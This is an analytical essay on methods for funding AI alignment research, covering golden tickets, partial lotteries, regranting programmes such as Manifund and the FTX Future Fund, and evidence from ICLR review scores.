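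The study can't separate the effects of long terms, tolerance of failure, freedom to change projects and detailed feedback, because investigators received all four together. They also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees. Talented students may have sought out their laboratories, and the juries may have been good at spotting people about to try something new. The rise in failures is harder to explain by talent or money alone, so Azoulay and colleagues give it much weight.

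A central panel funding alignment research could therefore support more adventurous work without changing how it votes, by giving proven researchers several years of money and letting them drop projects that aren't working. A regrantor who makes six-month grants and expects results before renewing them may get cautious research, even if completely independent.

The freedom to choose how to use a grant mattered a great deal to the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but opposed the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. Letting one reviewer overrule the others wouldn't have helped him, because none of them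 supported the project.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used golden tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme, where every reviewer can guarantee funding for one proposal in each round. The US National Science Foundation's technology directorate described a similar scheme in 2023, and the agency's budget request for 2027 proposes trials. According to Wang, nobody has yet shown that such votes pick better projects than other methods. The published study of the Villum scheme used interviews and surveys to learn how grantees saw risk, and didn't compare the grantees' results with those of other researchers.

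Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use their tickets. In one Swiss funding call, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line. It is less clear whether these reviewers knew something the others didn't or had overrated the project.

Suppose two proposals both average 5, one with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 5 and the other with 9, 4, 4 and 3. If the reviewers' errors are independent, follow a bell curve and are equally large on average, the average contains all the information in the scores about quality. The 9 is then just a large error, and the two proposals are equally good bets.

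The case for golden tickets depends on some reviewers knowing more than others. If the 9 came from a specialist whose typical error is 1 point, and the others' typical error is 2 points, the specialist's score should get 57 percent of the weight, which raises the proposal's estimated quality from 5 to 6.7. But if the specialist gave the 3 and a generalist gave the 9, the estimate drops to 4.1. Golden tickets are therefore useful if only well-informed reviewers use them.

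### Wang's test

Wang looked for evidence of this in machine learning. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The study covers 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when reviewers used an unusual scale.

Suppose the conference had been able to accept a few more papers each year. Wang tried extra places equal to 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent of the number it had actually accepted, and filled them from the rejected papers in five ways:

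- Panel mean: take the papers with the highest average scores.
- Highest score: take those with the best single score, whatever the other reviewers thought.
- Score variance: take those whose reviewers disagreed most, in either direction.
- Lone support: take those with the largest gap between the best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers.
- Lottery: draw papers at random.

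Wang then ranked each paper from 0 to 100 by its citations over about two years, compared with other submissions from the same year. The table shows how many points higher the chosen papers ranked, on average, than papers drawn by lottery.

| Method | 1% extra places | 2% | 5% | 10% | 95% interval at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest score | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
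| Score variance | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone support | 3.8 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

With 10 percent extra places, or 686 papers, selecting by panel mean beat selecting by lone support by 7.75 points (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09). This difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest for any one paper but substantial across a portfolio. Lone support did about as well as the lottery at this budget, to within 5 points. With 5 percent extra places, the data couldn't establish that the two were this close. Wang chose the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results.

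In a second test, Wang compared pairs of rejected papers instead of ranking them. The papers in each pair had the same average score, year and number of reviewers, but only one had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance line. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, those with a supporter ranked only 0.17 points higher by citations, with an interval of −2.6 to 2.8.

Score variance did better than lone support by about 3 points at the 10 percent budget. One unusually hostile reviewer raises variance, as does one unusually keen reviewer, so the advantage may come partly from papers that a single hostile reviewer had scored down. That would fit the evidence that criticism has too much influence, but it is only a hint, because score variance did not clearly beat the lottery and its results varied a lot from year to year.

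### Should a funder back whatever excites one judge?

In Wang's results, lone support performed badly, but the highest single score did quite well, coming within about a point of the panel mean at the 10 percent budget. A paper with one very high score usually has other good scores too, whereas lone support selects papers that the other reviewers liked much less. When Wang adjusted the highest score for the panel's average, its advantage disappeared.

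This matters for the S-process, which can fund a project on one recommender's enthusiasm. If recommenders' favourites are mostly projects that their colleagues also rate fairly well, letting each person choose probably loses little compared with averaging. In the earlier, more extreme example, three projects each got a 10 from one recommender and a 1 from the other two. The ICLR data give no reason to expect such projects to do better than randomly chosen rejected ones, and the projects that everyone rated 5 to 7 look like safer choices.

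Wang's lone supporters had colleagues who read the same paper and weren't impressed. A regrantor is often the only person who has considered a project, so the absence of other supporters is very weak evidence against it. Wang's result therefore counts most strongly against a ticket that a reviewer uses after the panel has examined a proposal, and only weakly against giving people budgets to find projects that no panel has seen.

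Citation counts could also understate how well lone supporters pick papers. Nesvisky (2016) reports that Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that highly novel papers have less impact at first and more later, so a two-year count might miss their success. In Haining Wang's ICLR study, counting a third year of citations for the papers submitted up to 2022 increased the panel mean's lead over lone support from 11.0 to 12.2 points. If lone supporters were picking papers that gain citations slowly, the lead should eventually shrink, though three years may be too soon to see it.

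Averages are also a poor way to detect rare breakthroughs. Suppose lone support raised the share of chosen papers in the top 1 percent for citations from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. Among 686 papers, that would add about 14 outstanding ones, which might be worth far more than everything else the method lost. Yet the average rank would rise by only about one point, too little for this study to distinguish from chance. Those 14 papers would matter a great deal to a funder who thinks of alignment grants as research bets.

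Wang could find no citation record for about 30 percent of the rejected papers, and most of those without one date from 2022 or later. The panel mean stayed well ahead under three different assumptions about the missing papers, but these data can't rule out that they include exceptional work that was overlooked.

The study's most important limitation is that nobody in it used a golden ticket. ICLR reviewers could give as many high scores as they liked, and 62 percent of the rejected papers had at least one score at or above the estimated acceptance line. A reviewer with one ticket per round would have to choose a single favourite and might think much harder about it. They could also act on reasons that a score doesn't record, as programme directors can at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency. If the Long-Term Future Fund gave each manager one ticket a year and asked for a written justification,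 the tickets might be much better informed than a gap between two scores.

One strong supporter's vote might recover unusual alignment research that a panel passes over, but this is unproven. The ICLR results are the only direct comparison of these selection methods on work that a panel rejected, and they come from machine learning, the field closest to alignment. They suggest that an alignment fund with some extra money should first consider the projects that just missed its threshold, and should spend much on projects chosen by a single supporter only if it expects them to do better. However, one person's private knowledge of an applicant could matter more for research plans than it did for ICLR's finished papers.

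Villum Fonden is in the best position to find out whether one strong supporter's vote recovers unusual research that panels pass over. It has nine years of decisive votes by single reviewers and knows which applicants were rejected. It could follow the projects that one reviewer rescued and compare them with the highest-scoring proposals that no reviewer rescued.

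## Would a partial lottery do as well?

A funder that doubts its panel can rank good applications could use a partial lottery, in which experts decide which applications deserve funding and the funder chooses among those at random.

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a partial lottery for the NIH. If the agency could fund 10 percent of applications, reviewers would identify the best 20 to 30 percent and a computer would draw the winners from that group. The losers would go into another draw four months later without rewriting anything. Fang and Casadevall call the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random" because panels have so much trouble ranking strong applications.

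Supporters expect a real lottery to be cheaper and fairer. Reviewers could stop arguing over fine distinctions. They could still help a friend get into the draw, but they couldn't improve the friend's odds within it. An unusual proposal that reviewers judged sound but unexciting would have the same chance as their favourites. Avin's *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018) cites modelling work that supports lotteries, including Avin's own simulation of a central funder.

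A draw protects unusual work only if that work passes the first stage. Reviewers in the medical school experiment gave the most novel proposals lower scores, so a threshold would probably exclude many of them. The "triage" rule in Avin's simulation avoided this by drawing from projects that reviewers couldn't judge at all, which is a much bolder policy than drawing from projects they've approved.

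The savings on review are also fairly small. The NIH's review centre spent about $110 million a year on 75,000 applications, or less than $1,500 each. Applicants bear most of the cost of a competition, about 85 percent according to an Australian estimate that Schweiger and colleagues cite. They also cite studies in which a proposal took 25 to 50 days to write.

### Does a draw save applicants' time?

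Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant round as a contest. Each researcher has an idea of scientific value v and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal is more likely to win but takes more time away from research, and a good idea makes a strong proposal easier to write. The researcher chooses the strength x that maximizes

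(v₀ + v) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

Here η(x) is the chance of winning, and c is the value of the research the applicant gives up to write the application. The applicant recovers a share k of that loss, because writing sharpens ideas. v₀ is any private reward for winning, such as a promotion.

If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, each winner has to write a proposal just strong enough that the best applicant below the funding line won't try to match it. The winner with the weakest idea therefore gives up as much research to write the proposal as the grant will produce. When money gets scarcer, the people just below the line have better ideas and would work harder on their proposals to win, so everyone above them has to do the same.

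The table applies this to Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative settings, in which ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1, poor ideas are common, and there is no private reward.

| Method | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition that funds 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Competition that funds 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 45% qualify and a draw funds 15% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

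With the draw, a qualifying proposal has a one-in-three chance of a grant, so applicants put in a third as much work as they would if all qualifying proposals won. The funded projects are worth less on average than in the 15 percent competition, but the time saved more than makes up for it. If winning also brings a private reward of 0.25, applicants in the 15 percent competition lose slightly more research to writing proposals than the grants fund (0.85 against 0.81), while the draw still produces a net gain of 0.09.

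Real reviewers make mistakes, so applicants gain less from polishing a strong proposal and the contest is less wasteful. Gross and Bergstrom also chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them. But their model fits what happened when Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form. Researchers spent more time on their applications, as they might if effort depends on the value and number of grants rather than the length of the form.

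Evidence from an actual lottery is less encouraging. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed 126 applicants to a New Zealand scheme that uses a draw. Three quarters said the draw hadn't changed how long they spent on their application, and only 16 percent said they had spent less time. Applicants still had to convince a panel, and about two thirds of the applications that did so won money, so the draw didn't reduce the value of qualifying by much. A draw with longer odds might reduce the time spent on applications more.

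Saving applicants' time is probably a weak reason for alignment funders to draw lots. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 short applications. Even if each took two hours and applicants' time was worth $100 an hour, the total would be $120,000, or just over 1 percent of the money it recommended in grants. Some applicants surely spent longer, but applicants would have to spend many times longer on average for the waste to be comparable to that in academic science.

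### Three ways to run a draw

The simplest design is a uniform draw above a threshold. Experts reject every application below a minimum standard, and the rest have an equal chance of selection. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists the European Research Council and the British Academy among the funders that use this design.

This design does not use what the experts know about differences between proposals above the threshold. In the earlier example with three judges, a draw among all the proposals with majority support selected fewer good ones than funding the unanimous favourites first. Wang's study of rejected machine learning papers also found that using average scores did better than a draw, although that draw had no threshold, so it included weak papers.

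The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, limits the draw to proposals that its panel can't separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out the method:

1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6.
2. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, allowing for members who are generally harsh or generous.
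3. The model calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the chances that each rival is at least as good. If a proposal has two rivals, with chances of 30 and 10 percent, its expected rank is 1.4.
4. The foundation sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
5. It funds proposals whose range of likely ranks is entirely better than the line, rejects those whose range is entirely worse, and draws lots among the rest.

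The "range of likely ranks" is a 50 percent credible interval, so under the model the true rank is as likely to lie inside it as outside. Heyard and colleagues call the 50 percent level a political choice, made to keep the draws small. A 95 percent interval would send many more proposals into the draw. When they applied the method to fellowship applications from February 2020, the medicine panel, which had money for seven of the 14 proposals it discussed, would have funded five, rejected five and drawn two from the remaining four. Three of the five panels would have needed no draw.

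Goldberg and colleagues prove, however, that if a funder fully trusts a statistical model of its reviewers, it can always do at least as well by choosing without a draw. The Swiss foundation's model therefore doesn't imply that a draw will pick better research, though the foundation may still have good reasons to draw lots, such as fairness or shorter meetings.

Their alternative, called MERIT, is for funders who trust only a rough range for each proposal, such as from its lowest score to its highest. MERIT treats one proposal as better than another only if its whole range is above the other's. Many rankings may fit those comparisons, so MERIT sets each proposal's chance of funding to fund as many of the best proposals as possible, on average, if the least favourable of those rankings is the true one. A final adjustment ensures that a clearly weaker proposal is never funded while a clearly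 stronger one is rejected.

The example below compares the three designs when a funder can afford two of four proposals and the threshold is 5. For simplicity, it applies the Swiss rule to scores instead of ranks.

| Proposal | Range | Best estimate | Chance in threshold draw | Chance under Swiss rule | Chance under MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 to 9 | 8.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 5 to 9 | 7 | 50% | 100% | 33% |
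| C | 5 to 6 | 5.5 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| D | 4 to 6 | 5 | 50% | 0% | 33% |

A is clearly better than C and D, but it has a 50 percent chance of losing the threshold draw, in which case at least one of C and D gets a grant. The Swiss rule puts the line at 7 and funds A and B without a draw. MERIT always funds A, because only B could be better. Any of the other three could be second best, so they have equal chances of getting the second grant.

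MERIT gives D the same chance as B, even though B's best estimate is two points higher. This makes sense only if the funder has no confidence in its best estimates, and most funders probably have some. MERIT also assumes that all grants cost the same, which suits fellowship places better than alignment grants.

Under both the Swiss rule and MERIT, a larger budget can reduce an applicant's chances, because the line moves and more proposals enter the draw. A funder would struggle to explain this to applicants. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss rule to real data from 2020, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 percent.

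### What happened when funders tried it

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a threshold draw since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 each and support potentially transformative ideas. Three panel members read each anonymous six-page application, which qualifies if two of them say yes. A spreadsheet then puts the qualifying applications in random order.

The draw has decided few outcomes, because the panels turned down 308 of the 394 applications made between 2013 and 2019. Of the remaining 86, 56 won and 30 lost the draw. In 2016 and 2018 there was enough money for everybody who qualified, so nobody lost the draw. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 63 percent of respondents accepted a draw for these grants, but only 40 percent wanted one for other kinds. Winners were much more in favor of it than applicants the panel had rejected.

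The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, compared a jury with a lottery. Its "Experiment!" programme funded 183 risky projects from more than 5,000 applications between 2013 and 2021. From 2017, according to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 projects in each round. The foundation then put every project the jury considered fundable, including the jury's choices, into a drum and drew the same number again.

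About 60 percent of the projects in each group led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) also reports similar results for patents and later careers. This is encouraging, but the test was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. The draw can't have produced more than about half of the 183 grants, and a test with groups of that size could easily miss a true gap of up to 14 percentage points. The groups may also have overlapped, since the jury's favourites were included in the draw.

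Before 2017, women led one in six approved projects. With the draw, they led one in four, which matched their share of applications. Knoke attributes the change to more early-career winners, among whom women are better represented.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a threshold draw for its £10,000 Small Research Grants since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from around 600 per round to more than 1,100, and that about 60 percent pass the threshold. SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias* gives an overall success rate of 27 percent, so an applicant who passed the threshold had a little less than an even chance of receiving a grant.

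Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage won 17 percent of awards under the draw, up from 11 percent. Their share of applications also rose six points, from 13 to 19 percent, so the change seems to come from who applied rather than how the Academy chose. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that he had not expected this effect.

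The article's figures for all non-white researchers suggest that the draw itself helped too. Their share of applications rose from 25 to 35 percent, while their share of awards went from 19 to 34 percent. But these are before-and-after comparisons, and the Academy has extended the trial to 2028 partly because it needs more time to see what research the grants produce.

A German foundation for innovation in higher education held a lottery before peer review in its 2024 funding round (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*). 6,033 people submitted outlines of up to 1,500 characters, and the foundation selected 500 at random to submit full proposals. Reviewers read the 461 proposals it received, spending just under two hours on each, and the foundation funded 152 projects.

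An outline took applicants and their collaborators about 11 hours, compared with 72 for a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the round cost everyone involved €4.2 million worth of working time, and that ordinary peer review would have cost €13.1 million. The second figure depends on applicants' guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal without the draw. Women's share of awards was about 47 percent, up from 38 percent in 2022, when the foundation used a first-come, first-served rule, so this isn't a comparison with ordinary review.

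Holding the draw before review saves the most time but carries the greatest risk of losing good projects, because even an outstanding project has only about a one-in-twelve chance of reaching a reviewer. It would be a poor choice for an alignment funder who expects a few exceptional projects to produce most of the benefit.

At the other extreme, *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss fellowship panels used random selection for only 8 of 134 applications. Some panel members had reservations at first, but acceptance grew. After a trial from 2018 to 2020, the Swiss foundation began drawing lots to break ties in all its schemes, according to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used*.

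### Objections to drawing lots

Unlike a pure lottery, a partial lottery can give applicants feedback, because experts have read every application. Fang and Casadevall would send critiques only to applicants who fail the first stage. Those who pass but lose the draw still learn that their work was good enough to enter it. Shah thinks this makes it easier for them to report back to their universities. Knowing this would also help newcomers decide whether to stay in alignment research, since they can learn very little from an unexplained rejection.

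Winning a draw may carry less prestige than being a panel's first choice. This didn't seem to trouble the Volkswagen Foundation's grantees. Dagmar Simon, who helped evaluate the programme, attributes that to the foundation's high reputation and thinks a lesser-known funder's grants would probably have lost prestige. Most alignment funders are young and little known outside the field, so they should take this risk seriously. But lower prestige has some advantages if applicants waste effort chasing it, as they do in Gross and Bergstrom's model.

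*Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* raises another concern, that applicants would develop their ideas less thoroughly. The New Zealand survey is somewhat reassuring, since most applicants reported working as hard as they otherwise would have.

Donors may also want to be able to justify their choices. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, suspects that few agencies have tried lotteries because staff and politicians find them unpalatable. Alignment donors don't answer to voters, and they can defend a threshold and a set of odds as easily as a ranking. Evaluators may have more to lose, because those at Lightcone Commons earn a percentage of the money donors trust them to direct, and one who admits to choosing at random among the last ten projects may attract less of it.

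Harmful projects are a more serious problem. A quality threshold may not exclude a competent project that would speed up dangerous capabilities, and once such a project qualifies, it has the same chance of being drawn as any other. Fang and Casadevall argue that experts can still weed out infeasible or badly conceived work, but spotting danger is a different skill. An alignment funder should therefore screen for harm separately before the draw, preferably by sharing warnings with other funders, and investigate the winners again before paying them.

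Finally, there may be too few good applicants to need a draw. Favaloro's team at Open Philanthropy found few excellent projects ready for funding, and the available money has grown a great deal since. If a funder can afford everything above its threshold, as New Zealand could in two of seven years, a lottery changes nothing. If it lowers the threshold to enlarge the pool, it may fund worse projects. A draw makes more sense for fellowships, because extra money increases mentors' hours only slowly, and for selections with a fixed budget, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

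### Has anyone in alignment used lots?

No alignment funder or fellowship appears on Goldberg and colleagues' list of adopters, and none of the alignment funders' procedures described earlier includes a draw among applications, though a small programme may have settled ties at random without announcing it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest. Tallinn chooses its recommenders partly at random, so chance affects which projects get money, but only through the choice of recommenders.

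A fund that scores its applications could add a lottery without changing much else. With a threshold of 2.9, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund could approve everything above 3.4, reject everything below 2.4 and draw lots in between, because the managers' scores could well be off by that much. The managers would spend less time debating close cases and would still decide the applications they felt most strongly about.

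### Winners and losers as an experiment

Funders usually can't tell how much a grant achieved, because the people who won it may have been stronger candidates to begin with. A lottery among applicants who passed the same test removes this problem, because chance alone decides who wins. Any systematic difference in what winners and losers do later is then an effect of winning.

*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used New Zealand's draw in this way, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95 percent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The intervals are wide enough that the grants could have reduced publications by a third or raised them by more than a third. Some losers may also have found money elsewhere, which would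 hide part of any benefit.

This kind of comparison measures what a grant does for people who qualify. It doesn't show whether a panel chooses better than chance, which requires running a panel and a lottery on the same applications. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2022), a Danish funder, planned such a test for 2022 to 2024. Its panels would make their usual decisions on borderline applications, and a separate lottery would choose from the same group.

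Alignment funders could measure an outcome that appears sooner than citations, such as whether applicants are still working in the field two years later. If 60 percent of lottery winners and 40 percent of losers were, a study would need about 95 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 50 and 40 percent, it would need about 385 in each group. Most alignment funds are too small to run either study alone and would have to pool their draws. BlueDot Impact makes many small grants and might be able to run the smaller study alone, if enough of its applicants are close to its funding line.

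## What have individuals with their own budgets funded?

Regranting leaves nearly all of a funding decision to one person. This regrantor, who usually has another job, looks for projects, and an intermediary organization checks the grants and pays them out.

Two programmes have given individuals their own budgets to fund AI safety work on a notable scale. The FTX Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran one in 2022, and Manifund has run one since 2023. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) asked for people with good judgement, wide networks and ideas that the fund's staff would probably miss. Manifund looks for much the same, plus at least five free hours a month. It mostly avoids inviting professional grantmakers, because they can already get projects funded.

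| | Future Fund, to mid-June 2022 | Manifund, April 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | More than 100 | 13 |
| Usual budget | $100,000 to a few million | $100,000 or more |
| Grants | 168 | 146 |
| Total given | $31M | $2.0M |
| Grants under $50,000 | 110 | 136 |
| Regrantors' names | Private | Public, usually with reasons |

Future Fund staff screened every recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. A shared check like this is a sensible guard against the unilateralist's curse because it covers all the regrantors. Manifund's regrantors make grants alone and publish their reasoning, and Manifund can get money to a grantee in under a week.

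Both programmes give more money to regrantors whose early grants look good. The Future Fund also paid its regrantors, based partly on whether it later funded the projects they had started. This rewarded them for finding projects the fund liked, even though it wanted them to find ones it would miss.

### What the Future Fund reported before it collapsed

The FTX Future Fund (2022) preferred regranting to the other methods it had tried. Its open call had drawn over 1,700 applications, of which it funded 69. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar, not counting the regrantors' own time. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants at all, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money.

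Most of the regrants went to projects that the staff would not otherwise have known about. But the staff would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the grants, by value, even without deferring much to the regrantor. Regrantors may therefore have helped mainly by finding projects, and only occasionally by backing something the staff would have rejected. The 80 percent figure is weak evidence about small grants, however, because 11 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for about three quarters of the money. One of them, $5 million for Ought's research assistant Elicit, was nearly half of everything regrantors gave to AI projects.

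A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. Leach hadn't applied for funding, so a panel choosing among applications could not have picked his project.

The fund planned to review the quality of its grants systematically in October 2022. FTX failed in November, and the fund apparently never published a review. More than a hundred people had been deciding separately how to spend money from the same fortune, and they all lost their budgets at once. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes grantees who had no funding, or who had received money and feared they would have to return it.

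### Manifund's regrantors often back the same projects

Manifund lists all 331 regrants made since 2023, which total $5.1 million across 201 projects. The 2025 cycle, which ran into June 2026, is the easiest to study because the list gives the regrantor and amount for each grant. About half of that cycle's 146 grants were for $5,000 or less and paid for things like conference travel, a few months of a researcher's time, or a software tool. Ten grants of $50,000 or more accounted for 43 percent of the money.

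Two regrantors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Joel Becker, then at the evaluation group METR, together directed about 40 percent of the money. Although each regrantor could act alone, nearly two thirds of the total went to projects that at least two of them supported. Without the founder Austin Chen's contributions, which are mostly small, the share is still a little over half. The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Five regrantors gave it $365,000.

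Overlap between regrantors isn't necessarily a failure. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000 from four regrantors, two of whom said it struggled to get money from the usual funders. If a large foundation avoids a project for fear of damage to its reputation, several regrantors may see the same gap and fill it. Other projects got all or most of their regrantor money from one person. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project was the only regrantor to back an unusual theoretical project on AI world models, giving it $40,000. Gavin Leech provided $97,000 of the $100,000 that regrantors gave to a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI.

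Regrantors may also run out of suitable projects before they run out of money. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, wanted to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims. He eventually gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone, and acknowledged that he had intended the money for something else.

### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's best-known regrant funded Jesse Hoogland's work on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had mentored Hoogland through the MATS fellowship. In 2023, when Hoogland wanted to spend six months on this research, Hubinger and three other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, gave the project $143,200, the team's first research funding.

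In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson calls this the sweet spot for regranting, because a donor who trusts Hubinger can benefit from what he privately knows about other people. A grant investigator at Coefficient Giving with the same connection would have to disclose it and might have to withdraw. Manifund treats the connection as a reason to make the grant, and says it would rather see Hubinger fund his former fellows than MATS itself. This makes good use of a mentor's knowledge, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a grant reflects that knowledge or loyalty.

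The four regrantors were not independent judges either. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that Weinberg and Kidd contributed because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement. Weinberg was also a founding engineer at Manifund and is married to Chen, as Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* discloses. Publishing the reasons for a grant helps others assess it, but also makes it easier for them to copy it.

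Hoogland's project became Timaeus, which announced its launch in October 2023 and soon received about $455,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed. Coefficient Giving gave it two grants totaling $3.5 million in 2025. Timaeus merged into Resolution in 2026.

### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a start-up and the regrantors as its investors:

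1. Credit Timaeus with 20 percent of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, or $32 million.
2. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, so its funding grew about 53 times.
3. If the regrantors' $143,200 grew as much, it is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regranting since the start.

Manifund picked this example afterwards, while raising money, but that alone doesn't sink the argument, because the $5.2 million includes everything spent on failures.

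The arithmetic is less reliable. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14 percent of the credit for Resolution's grant, the regrants are worth less than the budget. The calculation also leaves out dilution, the reduction in earlier investors' percentage ownership when a start-up sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself each year, the 2023 investors would have kept 51 percent (0.8³) of their original stake after three more rounds, and the regrantors' share would be worth $3.9 million. If Timaeus had sold more than about 12 percent a year, their share would be worth less than the budget.

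The method treats all the money Timaeus raised in 2023 as one round, so every dollar earns the same return and funders get no credit for being first, even though that is what Manifund most wants to show. By this method, the $426,000 that SFF recommended that year would be worth about $22.7 million, slightly more than the roughly $21 million SFF expected to distribute in the whole round. The S-process would therefore have paid for itself too, so the example can't show that regranting works better.

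Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received its later funding even without the regrants. If there was a 50 percent chance of that, the amount attributable to the regrants falls from $7.6 million to $3.8 million. Hoogland believes the public endorsements helped him win SFF's support. He also says the early money let the team start months sooner, a benefit that is better documented than the effect on later funding.

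The biggest problem is using Coefficient's grant as the measure of success. The $160 million pays for future research, and nobody knows yet what it will achieve. Part of the growth since 2023 comes from funders having more money. Under this measure, a regrantor who backs good work that Coefficient never comes to like would also score zero, even though such work is the main reason to have independent regrantors.

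The $143,200 grant gave a promising team a head start of several months, and other funders later supported the team. That's a good result for a grant of this size, but it isn't good evidence of a $7.6 million return.

### How many grants led nowhere?

In its 2026 fundraising post, Manifund describes six successes, all from grants made in 2023 and 2024. An AI model helped to rank the candidates. Besides Timaeus, they are:

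- $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has assessed the welfare of AI models for Anthropic.
- $27,500 in separate grants to Neuronpedia and the researcher Joseph Bloom, who went on to build widely used tools for studying the inner workings of AI models.
- $190,000 for a set of questions that measures whether AI models have dangerous knowledge, now a standard test for methods that try to remove it.
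- $38,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast that now has five full-time staff.
- $335,000 for Apollo Research, which had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Manifund itself finds this one less exciting.

These grants went to seven recipients and totaled about $741,000, or 24 percent of what regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle. Regrantors backed at least 113 projects in that period, so Manifund presents about 6 percent of them as major successes. Including others it mentions with approval, such as the *AI Frontiers* newsletter, might bring the figure to about 10 percent.

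At most about 90 percent of the grants therefore led nowhere, and the real figure is surely lower, because a small grant can help somebody's career without producing anything that belongs in a fundraising post. Many grants probably had middling results. For example, Leech updated a survey of AI safety research in 2024 with $9,000 from two regrantors. Leech published it, and Open Philanthropy contributed another $5,000 after noticing the project through Manifund. But it got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was not especially pleased with the grant, though Richardson would still have made it.

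Manifund's records list grant amounts and often the reasons for them, but not outcomes, so they can't narrow the range much further. Someone outside Manifund could pick 40 of its older grants at random, match them with 40 of similar size that the Long-Term Future Fund made in the same years, and ask experts to grade all 80 without knowing who funded them. This would take a few weeks and would give donors better evidence than selected successes.

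### ARPA-E's programme directors

The best data on individual discretion come from ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research. It hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. Each director designs a programme around a technical goal, such as cheaper car batteries, and invites proposals. Outside experts score these from 1 to 5, but the director can ignore the scores. The head of the agency makes the formal decision and almost always follows the director's recommendation.

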